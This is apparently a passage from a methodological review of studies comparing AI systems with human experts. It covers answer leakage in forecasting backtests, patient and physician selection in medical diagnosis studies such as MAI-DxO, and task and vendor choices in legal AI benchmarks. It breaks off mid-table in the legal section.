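To measure such clues, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions of this kind, without any news articles. It got up to 80% of later questions right. They describe these questions as having four options in their appendix, which would put guessing at 25%, but as yes-or-no questions in their main text. The method got only 55% on Metaculus questions and 59% on Manifold ones. Questions written after the event also have no human forecasts from before it, so a fair human baseline is hard to add later.

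Search engines can also leak answers. Many let users exclude pages published after a given date, but a page can change while keeping its original date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January through September of that year. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize.

Later events can also affect which old pages a search engine ranks first. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. The ranking can therefore provide clues about later events even if every page in the results was written before them.

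A model's stated knowledge cutoff is not strict either. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for GPT-4o, and the model at first said it knew of no meeting between presidents Biden and Xi in 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it described their meeting in San Francisco on 15 November. They don't treat this as proof, because in October the press had discussed a possible visit, and the model could have guessed the date.

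Finally, a human forecast can leak even if the outcome does not. This can happen only on questions people have forecast, so it particularly affects the overlap set. For example, Manifold users have been betting since May 2023 on whether AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explaining their reasoning. A model that has read those pages can repeat the crowd's probability, much as some models copy a market price from their prompt.

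### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Some researchers have tried to make old questions usable by telling the model to answer as if it knew nothing from after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this on nine models with 477 Metaculus questions, telling the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. About 200 of the questions had resolved before the earliest model cutoff, and 276 resolved after the latest.

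Without the instruction, the models did much better on the old questions than on the new ones. The instruction closed 48% of that gap. It worked best on business questions (91%) and worst on politics and geopolitics (33%). Li and colleagues suggest that events such as elections are harder for models to ignore because they get so much coverage.

They also scored the Metaculus crowd, using only forecasts from each question's first two weeks.

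| Questions | Crowd's Brier score | Models' average |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved before all the cutoffs | 0.232 | 0.11 |
| Resolved after all the cutoffs | 0.243 | 0.24 |

The models appear to forecast far better than the crowd on the old questions, but the two are level on the new ones. The paper presents 0.11 as the models' score with the instruction, but it is probably their score without the instruction, since the gap of 0.13 is about twice the gaps the paper reports for instructed models. With the instruction, the models would have scored roughly 0.17 on the old questions, still well ahead of the crowd.

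Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the problem. When the researchers also asked for step-by-step reasoning, over 98% of the explanations did not refer to anything after the cutoff date, yet a gap remained. Models trained specifically for reasoning referred to later information less often than the others but had larger gaps.

Part of the remaining gap may instead come from how far ahead the model had to forecast. The old questions had resolved by about April 2024, and the new ones resolved in 2025. A model that used only knowledge from before 2023 would have to forecast much further ahead on the new questions, and would probably do worse on them. The crowd didn't have this disadvantage because it forecast at the time.

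A comparison of two models on the same questions is better evidence. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, with a training cutoff around the end of that year, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, with a September 2024 cutoff, scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions after both cutoffs, DeepSeek-V3.2 was slightly worse, at 0.23 against 0.21. Its earlier lead therefore probably came from its training data. This check covers only two models, and the paper does not report how many questions it used.

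However, old questions do not always make models look better than they are. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models, without search, on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. Claude Opus 4.1, with an estimated cutoff of March 2025, scored 0.211 on questions resolved by the end of 2024 and 0.183 on those resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards (lower is better). The older questions seem to have been harder, because two Qwen models trained before either period also did 0.02 to 0.03 worse on them. Even allowing for that, Opus 4.1 shows no overall benefit from having trained on data from the earlier period. (The other three Claude models have cutoffs after 30 June 2025, so they may have seen some answers to the newer questions.) Many of the questions were about sports or cryptocurrency prices, and a model may not remember such minor events even if they were in its training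 data.

### A 2024 claim of superhuman forecasting

In September 2024, *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) announced FiveThirtyNine, a forecasting system built on GPT-4o at the Center for AI Safety. The system searched for news and opinion articles, listed reasons for and against the event, weighed them and stated a probability. Phan and colleagues backtested it on 177 Metaculus questions, relying on GPT-4o's stated knowledge cutoff and a search engine's date limit. They reported that it was right on 87.7% of the questions (±1.4 points), against 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd. They called the system superhuman because crowds mostly forecast better than any one person.

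The Brier scores, as given in Metaculus's review *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), were also close.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| FiveThirtyNine | 0.0999 |
| Metaculus crowd | 0.0952 |
| FiveThirtyNine after recalibration | 0.0934 |

The system was ahead only after recalibration by Platt scaling, which in its simplest form multiplies the log odds of every forecast by a constant. With a constant of √3, for example, a forecast of 70% becomes 81%. This helps forecasters who stay too close to 50%. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* asks whether the system would still have won if the crowd's forecasts had been recalibrated the same way. FutureSearch sells AI forecasting and declares a conflict of interest, but the question is fair, since crowd forecasts can also be too cautious.

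Other critics argued that answers had leaked. One of the 177 questions asked whether Israel would attack Iran before 1 May 2024. A commenter in *AI forecasting bots incoming* searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran" with a date limit of 1 October 2023. The first result was dated August 2022 but included updates from 19 April 2024. The commenter later found that the system's code checked when articles had last changed, but doubted that the check was reliable. Paleka and colleagues note that the system also had a filter to discard articles that obviously contained later information.

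The knowledge cutoff was also in doubt. Danny Halawi, lead researcher on the 2024 system that trailed the crowd, pointed out that GPT-4o's knowledge included Mike Johnson's election as speaker of the US House of Representatives. The election took place at the end of October 2023 and was the subject of one of the Metaculus questions.

Halawi then ran the published code on 324 other questions, all opened after November 2023. The system scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141, so the system did clearly worse than the crowd after nearly matching it before. One commenter wanted someone else to repeat the test before trusting it.

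Leakage would have to be extensive to explain the whole difference. In Halawi's test, the system's score was 38% worse than the crowd's. With the same gap on the original questions, the system would have scored about 0.132 there. To bring that down to 0.0999, the system would have needed perfect scores from leaked answers on about 24% of the 177 questions. That many may have leaked, but the two sets of questions could also have differed in how well they suited the system.

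The dispute is now mostly of historical interest, because current systems are far better than GPT-4o. But it showed that an AI can match a crowd in a backtest and then fail to match it on the next set of questions.

### The AIA Forecaster

Alur and colleagues' 2025 system is a stronger case. On 498 ForecastBench forecasts that had resolved or had a provisional score, it scored 0.1076, against 0.1110 for the superforecasters' median, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.15). On a later snapshot with 602 forecasts, the scores were 0.1099 and 0.1152 (p = 0.09). Alur and colleagues concluded that their system matched superforecasters.

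They also addressed the recalibration objection. Their system uses Platt scaling with a constant of √3, which they took from earlier research rather than fitting it to the test. When they also recalibrated the superforecasters' forecasts, using the constant that gave the superforecasters their best score, the AI was still slightly ahead.

Leakage was harder to rule out. They found that it came mainly from web pages with live data and from pages that people keep updating. In one case, they asked a search service about a company's shares with a cutoff date of 21 July 2024, and the reply included the share price from July 2025. In another, a current Wikipedia page gave a chess player's rating from five months after the cutoff.

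Alur and colleagues had a language model flag search responses that contained later information, then checked 502 responses by hand.

| | Leak | No leak |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 412 |

The automated check missed 9 of the 25 leaks, and four fifths of its flags were false alarms. The researchers estimate from this exercise that about 1.65% of all search results leaked. The rate in the hand-checked responses was 5%, perhaps because flagged responses made up a larger share of that sample.

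They then tested how much the leaks could affect the score, using a version of the system without its final processing steps. This version scored 0.1159. Removing every flagged response changed the score to 0.1161, and entering a forecast of 50% for every question with at least five flags changed it to 0.1166. The larger change, 0.0007, is only a fifth of the system's lead over the superforecasters.

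These checks are reassuring but incomplete. Removing flagged responses does not remove leaks that the automated check missed. The supposed worst case keeps questions with one to four flags, even though a single leak can give away an answer. The automated check searches the text for later information, so it would not detect a ranking that later events had influenced.

Very few leaked questions would be enough to create the lead. Suppose the AI and the superforecasters were really tied at 0.111. Perfect scores on leaked questions would bring the AI down to 0.108 if L were:

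**1 − 0.108 / 0.111 = 2.7%**

With unrounded scores, the figure is 3.1%, or about 15 of the 498 forecasts. If the leaks were on questions where the AI would otherwise have scored 0.25, seven leaks would be enough.

This figure can't be compared directly with the 1.65%, which is a share of search results, not questions. The system makes many searches for each question. If it used ten results per question, each with an independent 1.65% chance of leaking, about 15% of questions would have at least one leak. Real leaks probably cluster on certain questions, and many don't reveal the outcome, so the share of questions with a useful leak could be well above or below 2.7%.

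Another result from the same researchers shows that leakage can reverse a comparison. When they used OpenAI's open model OSS-120b on their set of 1,610 prediction-market forecasts, it also scored 0.1076, which would have beaten the market's 0.1106. But the researchers call this apparent success a mirage, because 17% of the model's news queries had leaked information about the event, affecting 57% of the set.

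None of this proves that leakage created the main system's lead over the superforecasters. The live test on 64 markets is some evidence against a large effect, because nobody knew the outcomes when the system answered. If leaks had greatly improved its backtest results, the system should have done worse against the market in the live test than in the backtests. Instead, it trailed the market price on the 1,610 backtested forecasts and scored slightly better than the market price in the live test. But the markets were different, 64 are too few to separate the two scores statistically, and no superforecasters took part in the live test.

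Metaculus's reviewers think this team made the best-supported claim of parity with superforecasters, but they do not consider it established. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026 that newer systems had reached approximate parity on ForecastBench's live questions. That makes the 2025 claim more plausible, but it can't show how much leakage affected the original test.

### Preventing leaks and what it costs

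Researchers can limit a backtest to questions that resolved after the model's release. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model cannot have trained on anything later than its release date, unless its developer changes it afterwards. Even then, a developer can add recent facts to a chatbot's standing instructions. Limiting the questions this way also does not prevent leaks through search.

The main drawback of using only questions that resolved after a model's release is a smaller test. Developers now release models sooner after the training cutoff and replace them faster, so fewer questions resolve while a model is still current. A comparison of several models can use only questions that resolved after the newest model's release. The AIA Forecaster ran mainly on OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, so this rule would have excluded every outcome from 2024. If only 100 of 500 shared questions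 qualify, the standard error of the average difference more than doubles, assuming the same spread of scores.

Questions from one short period also tend to depend on the same events. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a set of coins that all have the same chance of heads, which is equally likely to be 2/3 or 1/3. An honest forecaster says 50% every time and scores 0.25. A forecaster who always says 2/3 expects to score 0.22 if the coins favour heads and 0.33 if they favour tails. The second forecaster does worse on average but wins about half of all long contests. Similarly, a system that was certain in September 2024 about who would win the US presidential election could have looked very good or very bad on questions about 2025. Testing over several separate periods reduces this problem but requires more questions.

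To deal with leaks through search, researchers can save pages as they stood on a given date and let the system search only this frozen collection. Building the collection takes work, and it will contain less than people could find on the open web at the time, which puts the AI at a disadvantage. A modern search tool may also rank the saved pages using what it learned from later events. Simple word matching or an older search model would avoid this but probably find worse material. For the AIA Forecaster, the difference between the weakest and the best search method was 0.0077, more than twice its lead over the superforecasters.

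Filtering ordinary search results to remove pages with later information takes less work, but it can make the test too easy. Before it was updated, a removed page may have pointed towards the wrong outcome and could have misled a person forecasting at the time. The AI can't be misled in the same way because it never sees the page.

Live questions are the most reliable protection against leaked outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Metaculus's Pros outperformed a team of the best bots on such questions in all four quarterly comparisons from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, although their lead in the fourth quarter of 2024 was not statistically significant. But a system in a live test can still find and copy human forecasts, and researchers may wait months or years for the results.

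People also have to answer the new questions, or they and the models will have no items in common. ForecastBench's first superforecasters and its latest models answered none of the same questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*.

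## Case and physician selection in medical studies

A forecasting question can enter a comparison once both sides have answered it and people know the outcome. A patient's case has to pass through more steps. Someone has to record it in a form the AI system can read, doctors have to establish the correct diagnosis, and researchers have to ask a doctor to assess the case for the study. Cases drop out at every step. By the selection-bias identity, these losses distort the result whenever the AI's lead over doctors differs between the missing cases and the rest.

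### Samples with more disease than the clinic sees

Most people who attend cancer screening are healthy. If one woman in 200 has breast cancer, a study needs about 20,000 women to include 100 cancers, and few radiologists have time to read that many scans for research. Researchers therefore often use enriched samples, in which the share of sick patients is much larger than in the clinic.

Enriching a sample with sick patients leaves a test's sensitivity (the share of sick patients it flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) unchanged if the sick and healthy patients in the sample are typical of those at the clinic. But overall accuracy depends on the proportion of patients who are sick. Suppose an AI has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, while a doctor has the reverse. If half the patients are sick, both are right 87.5% of the time. If only 10% are sick,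 the doctor is right 93.5% of the time and the AI 81.5%.

| Share of patients who are sick | AI's accuracy | Doctor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80.3% | 94.7% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 80.0% |

The doctor's overall accuracy is 14 points higher than the AI's in a screening clinic but 15 points lower in a sample with no healthy patients. A study can avoid this dependence on the mix of healthy and sick patients by reporting sensitivity and specificity separately.

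A study may still have chosen unusual patients within each group. Textbook cases of a disease are easier to tell from healthy volunteers than early cases are from patients with similar symptoms. Selecting cases because doctors found them difficult lowers those doctors' scores, just as filtering questions for Humanity's Last Exam lowered the scores of the models used to filter them.

### Images the system rejects

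Google developed an AI system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage that can cause blindness. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports on its use at 11 clinics in Thailand. In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) as too poor to grade. Poor lighting was one cause, since most of the clinics had no room that nurses could darken for the photographs. The clinics told patients with rejected images to see a specialist.

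An accuracy figure or a comparison with human graders would leave out a fifth of the clinics' work if it were based only on the graded images.

Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey (2012) propose a remedy in *Use of 3×2 tables with an intention to diagnose approach to assess clinical performance of diagnostic tests*. The usual table for a diagnostic test has two rows, for positive and negative results. They add a third for unreadable results, which they count as errors whether or not the patient is sick. The term "intention to diagnose" is modeled on "intention to treat", the rule that a drug trial should count everyone it assigned to a drug, including people who never took it.

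Here is such a table for a hypothetical AI and 1,000 patients.

| AI's result | Sick | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 73 |
| Negative | 7 | 657 |
| Unreadable | 30 | 170 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

The AI's performance depends heavily on how the analysis treats the third row.

| Treatment of unreadable images | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 63 / 70 = 90% | 657 / 730 = 90% |
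| Counted as errors | 63 / 100 = 63% | 657 / 900 = 73% |
| Counted as positive | 93 / 100 = 93% | 657 / 900 = 73% |

Suppose a human grader reads all 1,000 images with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%. On the 800 images that the AI could read, the human's figures rise to 84% and 87% because those images are clearer. The AI therefore scores higher than the human on both measures on the shared images, but lower on both over all patients if unreadable images count as errors.

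Counting unreadable images as errors can be too harsh. If a clinic refers every patient with an unreadable image, as the Thai clinics did, the sick patients among them still reach a specialist. The last row of the table describes that clinic better. The drawback of referring all these patients is that 170 healthy people make an unnecessary trip.

Including or excluding unreadable scans also changes results in real data. Schuetz and colleagues looked at 120 studies of CT scans of the heart's arteries and found 26 with enough detail to calculate results both ways. Including the unreadable scans lowered average sensitivity in those 26 from 98.2% to 92.7%.

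### Cases without a confirmed diagnosis

Researchers can score an answer only if they know the patient's condition, and confirming it may take a biopsy or an operation, which doctors do not order for everyone. Verification bias arises when the patients who get the confirming test differ from those who do not.

In studies that compare AI with doctors, one side's opinion often decides which patients get the test that confirms the diagnosis. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 skin lesions, of which 100 are cancers. A doctor flags 80 of the cancers and 90 harmless lesions, and the clinic biopsies only these 170. Researchers later run an AI on the photographs. It would have flagged 85 of the 100 cancers, including 13 of the 20 the doctor missed.

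| | The 170 lesions with a biopsy | All 1,000 lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's sensitivity | 80 / 80 = 100% | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| AI's sensitivity | 72 / 80 = 90% | 85 / 100 = 85% |
| Doctor's specificity | 0 / 90 = 0% | 810 / 900 = 90% |
| AI's specificity | 60 / 90 = 67% | 765 / 900 = 85% |

Both comparisons reverse when only the biopsied lesions are counted. The doctor seems to find every cancer, because nobody confirmed the ones she missed. She also seems unable to recognise a harmless lesion, because the ones she correctly cleared were never biopsied. A study using these data would wrongly favour the doctor on cancer detection and the AI on false alarms.

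Some studies treat a doctor's judgment as the correct answer without confirming it. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared the urgency levels assigned by seven language models with those that 25 emergency physicians had assigned to 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital. The best models agreed with the physicians on 61.7% of patients. The physicians would have scored 100% by definition, and a model that was right where a physician was wrong was marked wrong. The result therefore cannot show whether the models triaged worse than doctors. Asking a second physician to triage some of the same patients independently would at least show how often doctors agree with one another.

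The problem can also affect part of a sample. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Google's AMIE system questioned patients before they saw a primary care doctor. An internist later reviewed all the charts and recorded whether each final diagnosis came from a diagnostic test, a specialist or only the primary care doctor's judgment. The researchers call the last a less robust standard, and they analysed AMIE's accuracy separately for each. Tests and specialists are a better standard, but using them creates the same problem of unequal information as in the forecasting studies, because AMIE had to answer before the test results and specialists' diagnoses existed.

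### Which doctors take part

For a long time, most studies of medical AI did not test doctors on the same patients. *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases from medical imaging* (Liu, Faes and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 82 studies of AI that reads medical images. Only 25 tested the AI on data from outside its development set, and only 14 of those also tested health professionals on the same sample. In those 14, average sensitivity was 87.0% for AI and 86.4% for the professionals. These systems predate today's language models, so this near-equal result is out of date.

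Even when AI and doctors are tested on the same cases, the result depends on which doctors are chosen. *Performance evaluation of large language models* tested five models and 15 junior emergency doctors on 154 patients from a hospital in Zhejiang, China. The doctors named the main diagnosis correctly in 77.5% of cases, against 90.0% for DeepSeek-V3 and 86.0% for both ChatGPT-4o and Grok 3. The study describes its doctors accurately, and its results support the claim that three models did better than junior doctors at that hospital. They don't support the same claim about doctors in general, because the study tested only junior ones.

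### Microsoft's MAI-DxO

The choices of cases and doctors both affected one of the best-known claims in medical AI. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI announced that its MAI-DxO system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of published cases, more than four times the rate of "a group of experienced physicians".

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) made diagnostic exercises from 304 consecutive cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025. Each exercise starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI then asks questions and orders tests before committing to one diagnosis.

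A language model with access to the full case answers questions and supplies test results, making up plausible results for tests that the article doesn't mention. A second model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counts as correct. MAI-DxO uses a language model, usually OpenAI's o3, to play five doctors with different jobs, such as proposing diagnoses, challenging them and vetoing expensive tests.

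The AI worked on all 304 cases and the doctors only on the latest 56.

| Who answered | Cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors, on average | Latest 56 | 19.9% |
| The most accurate doctor | Latest 56 | 41% |
| MAI-DxO with a cost limit | All 304 | 79.9% |
| MAI-DxO without a cost limit | All 304 | 81.9% |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | All 304 | 85.5% |
| MAI-DxO, in an appendix | Latest 56 | 83.9% |

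The paper's abstract compares the AI's 80% with the doctors' 20%, but these scores come from different sets of cases. The mismatch hardly affects the result here. According to an appendix on how the system asks its questions, the AI got 47 of the doctors' 56 cases right (83.9%), which puts it 64 points ahead on shared cases.

The doctors also did not finish all 56 cases. The researchers asked them to complete as many as possible, in random order, and they averaged 36 each, for a total of 764 diagnoses out of a possible 1,176. If 19.9% is the share of all 764 that were correct, the doctors got about 152 right. Even if they had attempted the other 412 and got them all right, their accuracy would have been only 48%, so missing answers can't explain the AI's lead.

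Memorised cases cannot explain much of it either. A model may have trained on the journal's articles despite the paywall, but Nori and colleagues hid the 56 latest cases from the development team until the methods were final, and most of these appeared after the models' training cutoffs. A caption describes the cases as provably outside the training data, but this holds only for those published after the cutoffs. If the 83.9% on the 56 cases comes from the version without a cost limit, that version got 81.5% of the 248 older cases right. Memorisation would normally make the score higher on the older cases.

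Automatic grading could have favoured the AI, because the grader was also o3. Doctors at Microsoft checked the grades of 112 diagnoses, half of them made by humans, and disagreed with five. In four of the five, they thought the grader had been too strict.

The more serious limits concern what the 56 cases and 21 doctors represent. Nori and colleagues used consecutive cases instead of picking among those the journal published, but the journal had already picked them from an enormous number of patients. As the researchers say, it chooses cases for their difficulty and teaching value. None of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the study could not measure false alarms. A system that is too quick to suspect rare diseases could do very well on these cases but cause many needless biopsies in an ordinary clinic.

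Seventeen of the doctors worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They had a median of 12 years' experience, so it is accurate to call them "experienced", but a generalist would normally refer such patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect any one doctor to master the full range of these cases.

The doctors also had to work without search engines, language models or any other online source. Nori and colleagues' ban was reasonable because a search could have turned up the published case and its answer, but it also took away tools that doctors use at work. The doctors spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case, and they may have hurried because they were asked to complete as many as possible.

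The comparison is very strong evidence that, in a text simulation of difficult published cases, MAI-DxO finds the diagnosis far more often than generalists working alone from memory. It does not show how the system compares with specialists or hospital teams, or with any doctor on everyday patients.

A later version of the study, published in *Science* in October 2026, relaxed two of these restrictions. The Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) gives results for doctors who could use textbooks and the internet, and for a separate set of emergency admissions.

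| Cases | Doctors | Doctors correct | MAI-DxO correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 published cases | Without references | 22% | 83% |
| 304 published cases | With references | 36% | 83% |
| Emergency admissions | – | 47% | 80% |

Access to references reduced the AI's lead from 61 points to 47, and on emergency admissions it was 33. The AI's accuracy barely changed between the published cases and the emergency admissions, but the doctors did considerably better on the emergency admissions. Although a 33-point lead is still large, the published cases made the gap look larger than it was on emergency patients because the journal had selected cases that were hard for doctors.

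The two baselines also led to different headlines. The Korean report's subheading describes the AI as 3.7 times as accurate as doctors, based on the 22% baseline. Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026) describes it as more than twice as accurate as general physicians, which fits the 36% baseline. Revell's version is fairer because doctors can normally look things up, and it also specifies the kind of doctor tested. The comparison still left out specialists and teams. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the study did not establish any effect on patients' health, and a hospital study is to follow.

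### Randomly chosen emergency patients

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) avoided the journal's selection of cases by using real patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They compared OpenAI's o1 with two experienced internists on 76 patients at three stages of care. At each stage, o1 and the internists read the same text from the patient's record and listed up to five possible diagnoses. A list counted as correct if it included the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

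| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, after a nurse's first assessment | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The AI was ahead at every stage. Its lead over Physician 1 fell from nine patients on arrival to two at admission. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences at the first two stages but not the third.

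The sampling was much closer to ordinary practice than in the MAI-DxO study, but it excluded patients who went home or needed surgery. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, an earlier version of the paper. They drew 80 cases at random over two weeks from patients admitted to general medicine or medical intensive care. They could not retrieve one case, which left 79, and the published version has 76.

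When a study includes only admitted patients, its sample depends on doctors' decisions about whom to admit. If an emergency doctor missed a serious illness and sent the patient home, the case could not enter the sample, which favors the doctors. The sample also leaves out patients with minor complaints, whom doctors may have judged correctly and an AI might have overdiagnosed, which may favor the AI. Nobody can tell from the admitted patients alone which effect is larger.

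Two other internists, who co-wrote the paper, established the correct diagnoses by reading each patient's entire record, including follow-up visits. They then graded the answers without knowing who had written them. They initially gave the same grade to 54% of the answers and settled the rest by discussion.

Brodeur and colleagues consider the blinding successful because one grader said "can't tell" for 83.6% of the answers and the other for 94.4%. The first grader correctly identified the source of 15.2%. If that is a share of all answers, as it appears to be, about nine in ten of this grader's guesses were right. The blinding therefore worked for most answers but not all, though there is no evidence that the exceptions affected the grades.

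In the earlier version, Physician 1 left two answers blank and o1 left one. Brodeur and colleagues followed the intention-to-diagnose rule, giving each blank the lowest grade instead of dropping the case. Only three of the 711 answers from o1 and the two internists were blank, so the rule made little difference here, but it ensured that neither side could gain by not answering.

Another advantage of this study is that its records were unpublished, so o1 is unlikely to have seen them in training. The same paper also tested a preliminary version of o1 on 143 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Its list of diagnoses included the right one in 79.8% of cases from before its training cutoff and 73.5% of later ones. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.59), but the percentages imply only about 34 later cases. The results are also compatible with a true drop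 of 20 points, so the test could easily have missed an effect of memorisation.

The emergency comparison is limited because the AI and the internists gave second opinions on other doctors' work, and neither had to examine or question the patient. The records they used contained the treating doctors' findings and reasoning and, by the last stage, the admitting team's assessment. Brodeur and colleagues call the task a proof of concept and note that emergency decisions often concern urgent treatment and where to send the patient more than the exact diagnosis.

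The human baseline also consisted of two physicians. Physician 1 beat Physician 2 by 5 to 9 points, depending on the stage, while o1 beat Physician 1 by 3 to 12. A different pair of internists could have narrowed or widened the AI's lead, and a confidence interval that treats only the patients as a random sample does not include this uncertainty. Testing more doctors on the same 76 patients would reduce it more than testing the same two doctors on more patients.

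The earlier version concluded that the AI had shown "superhuman" abilities in every experiment. The published paper dropped that word from its title, but its abstract still overstates the results by reporting that the AI outperformed doctors in all experiments. On six unpublished test cases, the AI's 20-point lead over doctors using conventional resources was not statistically significant (p = 0.055). In another set of cases, the AI did not include significantly more of the must-not-miss diagnoses than doctors did.

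### Reporting the cases that dropped out

Readers could follow a case through each of these steps only because the researchers described them. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) lists what studies should disclose. It adds or changes 18 items in an older checklist for diagnostic tests.

Researchers using the checklist should report how they identified eligible patients and whether they used a consecutive, random or convenience sample. They should also give the number of patients at each stage of the study, preferably in a diagram, and explain how they handled missing and unreadable results in the analysis. The new items cover where the data came from, how researchers divided the data between developing and testing the AI, and whether they checked for performance differences between patient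 groups.

Full disclosure often lets readers work out the size of a bias, though it does not remove it. Nori and colleagues' counts of cases and diagnoses let readers do this, but their accuracy figure for the shared cases would have been more useful in the abstract than in an appendix.

### Randomising every patient

Researchers don't need shared cases if they randomly assign patients to one method or the other. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports such a trial of breast cancer screening in about 106,000 Swedish women. For half of the women, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. For the other half, an AI system rated each mammogram's risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of these mammograms, and two read those with the highest risk.

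The trial randomly assigned each woman to have her mammogram read under only one of the two methods, so there was no overlap set and no paired difference. Random assignment made the two groups alike on average, including in how many women had scans that were hard to read. Researchers could therefore compare the groups' results directly, as long as they counted every woman in the group she was assigned to. The trial had to be large because it gave up the precision of pairing and because cancer is rare among women who attend screening.

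The trial also dealt with verification bias by following the women after screening. A cancer missed by both the AI and the radiologists does not lead to a biopsy, but many such cancers cause symptoms before the next appointment. Gommers and colleagues counted these as missed. Screening with AI found 80.5% of all cancers in its group, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, without increasing false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

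The higher detection rate could partly reflect slow-growing cancers that would never have caused symptoms. Detecting them raises sensitivity, because it adds to the cancers found but not to those missed, yet it benefits no one. It doesn't affect the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings, which is why the trial used that number as its main outcome. By that measure, the trial showed that screening with AI was not appreciably worse than standard screening.

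The trial compared radiologists with AI support to radiologists without it. Radiologists made the decisions in both groups, so the trial did not test whether the AI alone would have found more cancers than they did.

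## Task, vendor and lawyer selection in legal studies

Most of the selection in the medical studies concerned patients. In legal studies, lawyers and AI systems often answer the same full set of questions, but the result still depends on which tasks the organisers set, which systems take part and which lawyers represent the profession. Companies that sell legal AI have made some of these choices.

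### A vendor's test on five contracts

In February 2018, the contract-review company LawGeex announced that AI had overtaken lawyers at spotting risks in "everyday business contracts" (*Artificial Intelligence More Accurate Than Lawyers for Reviewing Contracts, New Study Reveals*, 2018). The company had tested its own software and 20 experienced lawyers on the same five non-disclosure agreements, in which the parties promise to keep information secret. The software scored 94% and the lawyers averaged 85%.

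These figures are not the share of risks found. Artificial Lawyer's *LawGeex Hits 94% Accuracy in NDA Review vs 85% for Human Lawyers* (2018) explains that the score combines recall, the share of the real issues that a reviewer found, with precision, the share of the reviewer's flags that were right:

**score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

A lawyer who finds 80 of 100 issues and raises 10 false alarms has a recall of 80%, a precision of 89% and a score of 84%.

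The software and all 20 lawyers reviewed all five agreements, but the choice of task still introduced selection. LawGeex had trained its software on thousands of non-disclosure agreements, according to Feldman (2018), in *AI Proves to Be the Best Legal Mind for Contract Reviews*. The test used only non-disclosure agreements, the type of contract the software was best prepared for, while the announcement was about business contracts in general. The sample was also very small. Testing 20 lawyers gives a good idea of how lawyers perform on those five agreements, but not of how lawyers or the software would perform on others.

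The averages also don't show how widely the lawyers' scores varied. The best lawyer scored 94%, the same as the software, and the worst scored 67%, according to the World Economic Forum's *This AI outperformed 20 corporate lawyers at legal work* (2018). The best of 20 scores probably includes some luck, so the software may have been better than that lawyer too, but five agreements are too few to tell.

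### When vendors choose their tasks

Vals AI ran a much broader test, the first Vals Legal AI Report, in February 2025. Law firms supplied more than 500 samples of legal work covering seven tasks. Four companies entered their products, and each could choose which tasks to enter, according to LawSites' *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025). Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that the lawyers in the comparison came from Cognia, a company that takes on outsourced legal work, and that Vals AI graded both their work and the products' with automated software. The lawyers received the work as ordinary client requests and did not know they were in a study.

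Two of the products were Harvey Assistant, from the startup Harvey, and CoCounsel, from Thomson Reuters. Their scores come from Vals AI's product pages, *Harvey Assistant* (2025) and *CoCounsel* (2025).

| Task | Lawyers | Harvey | CoCounsel |
|---|---|---|---|
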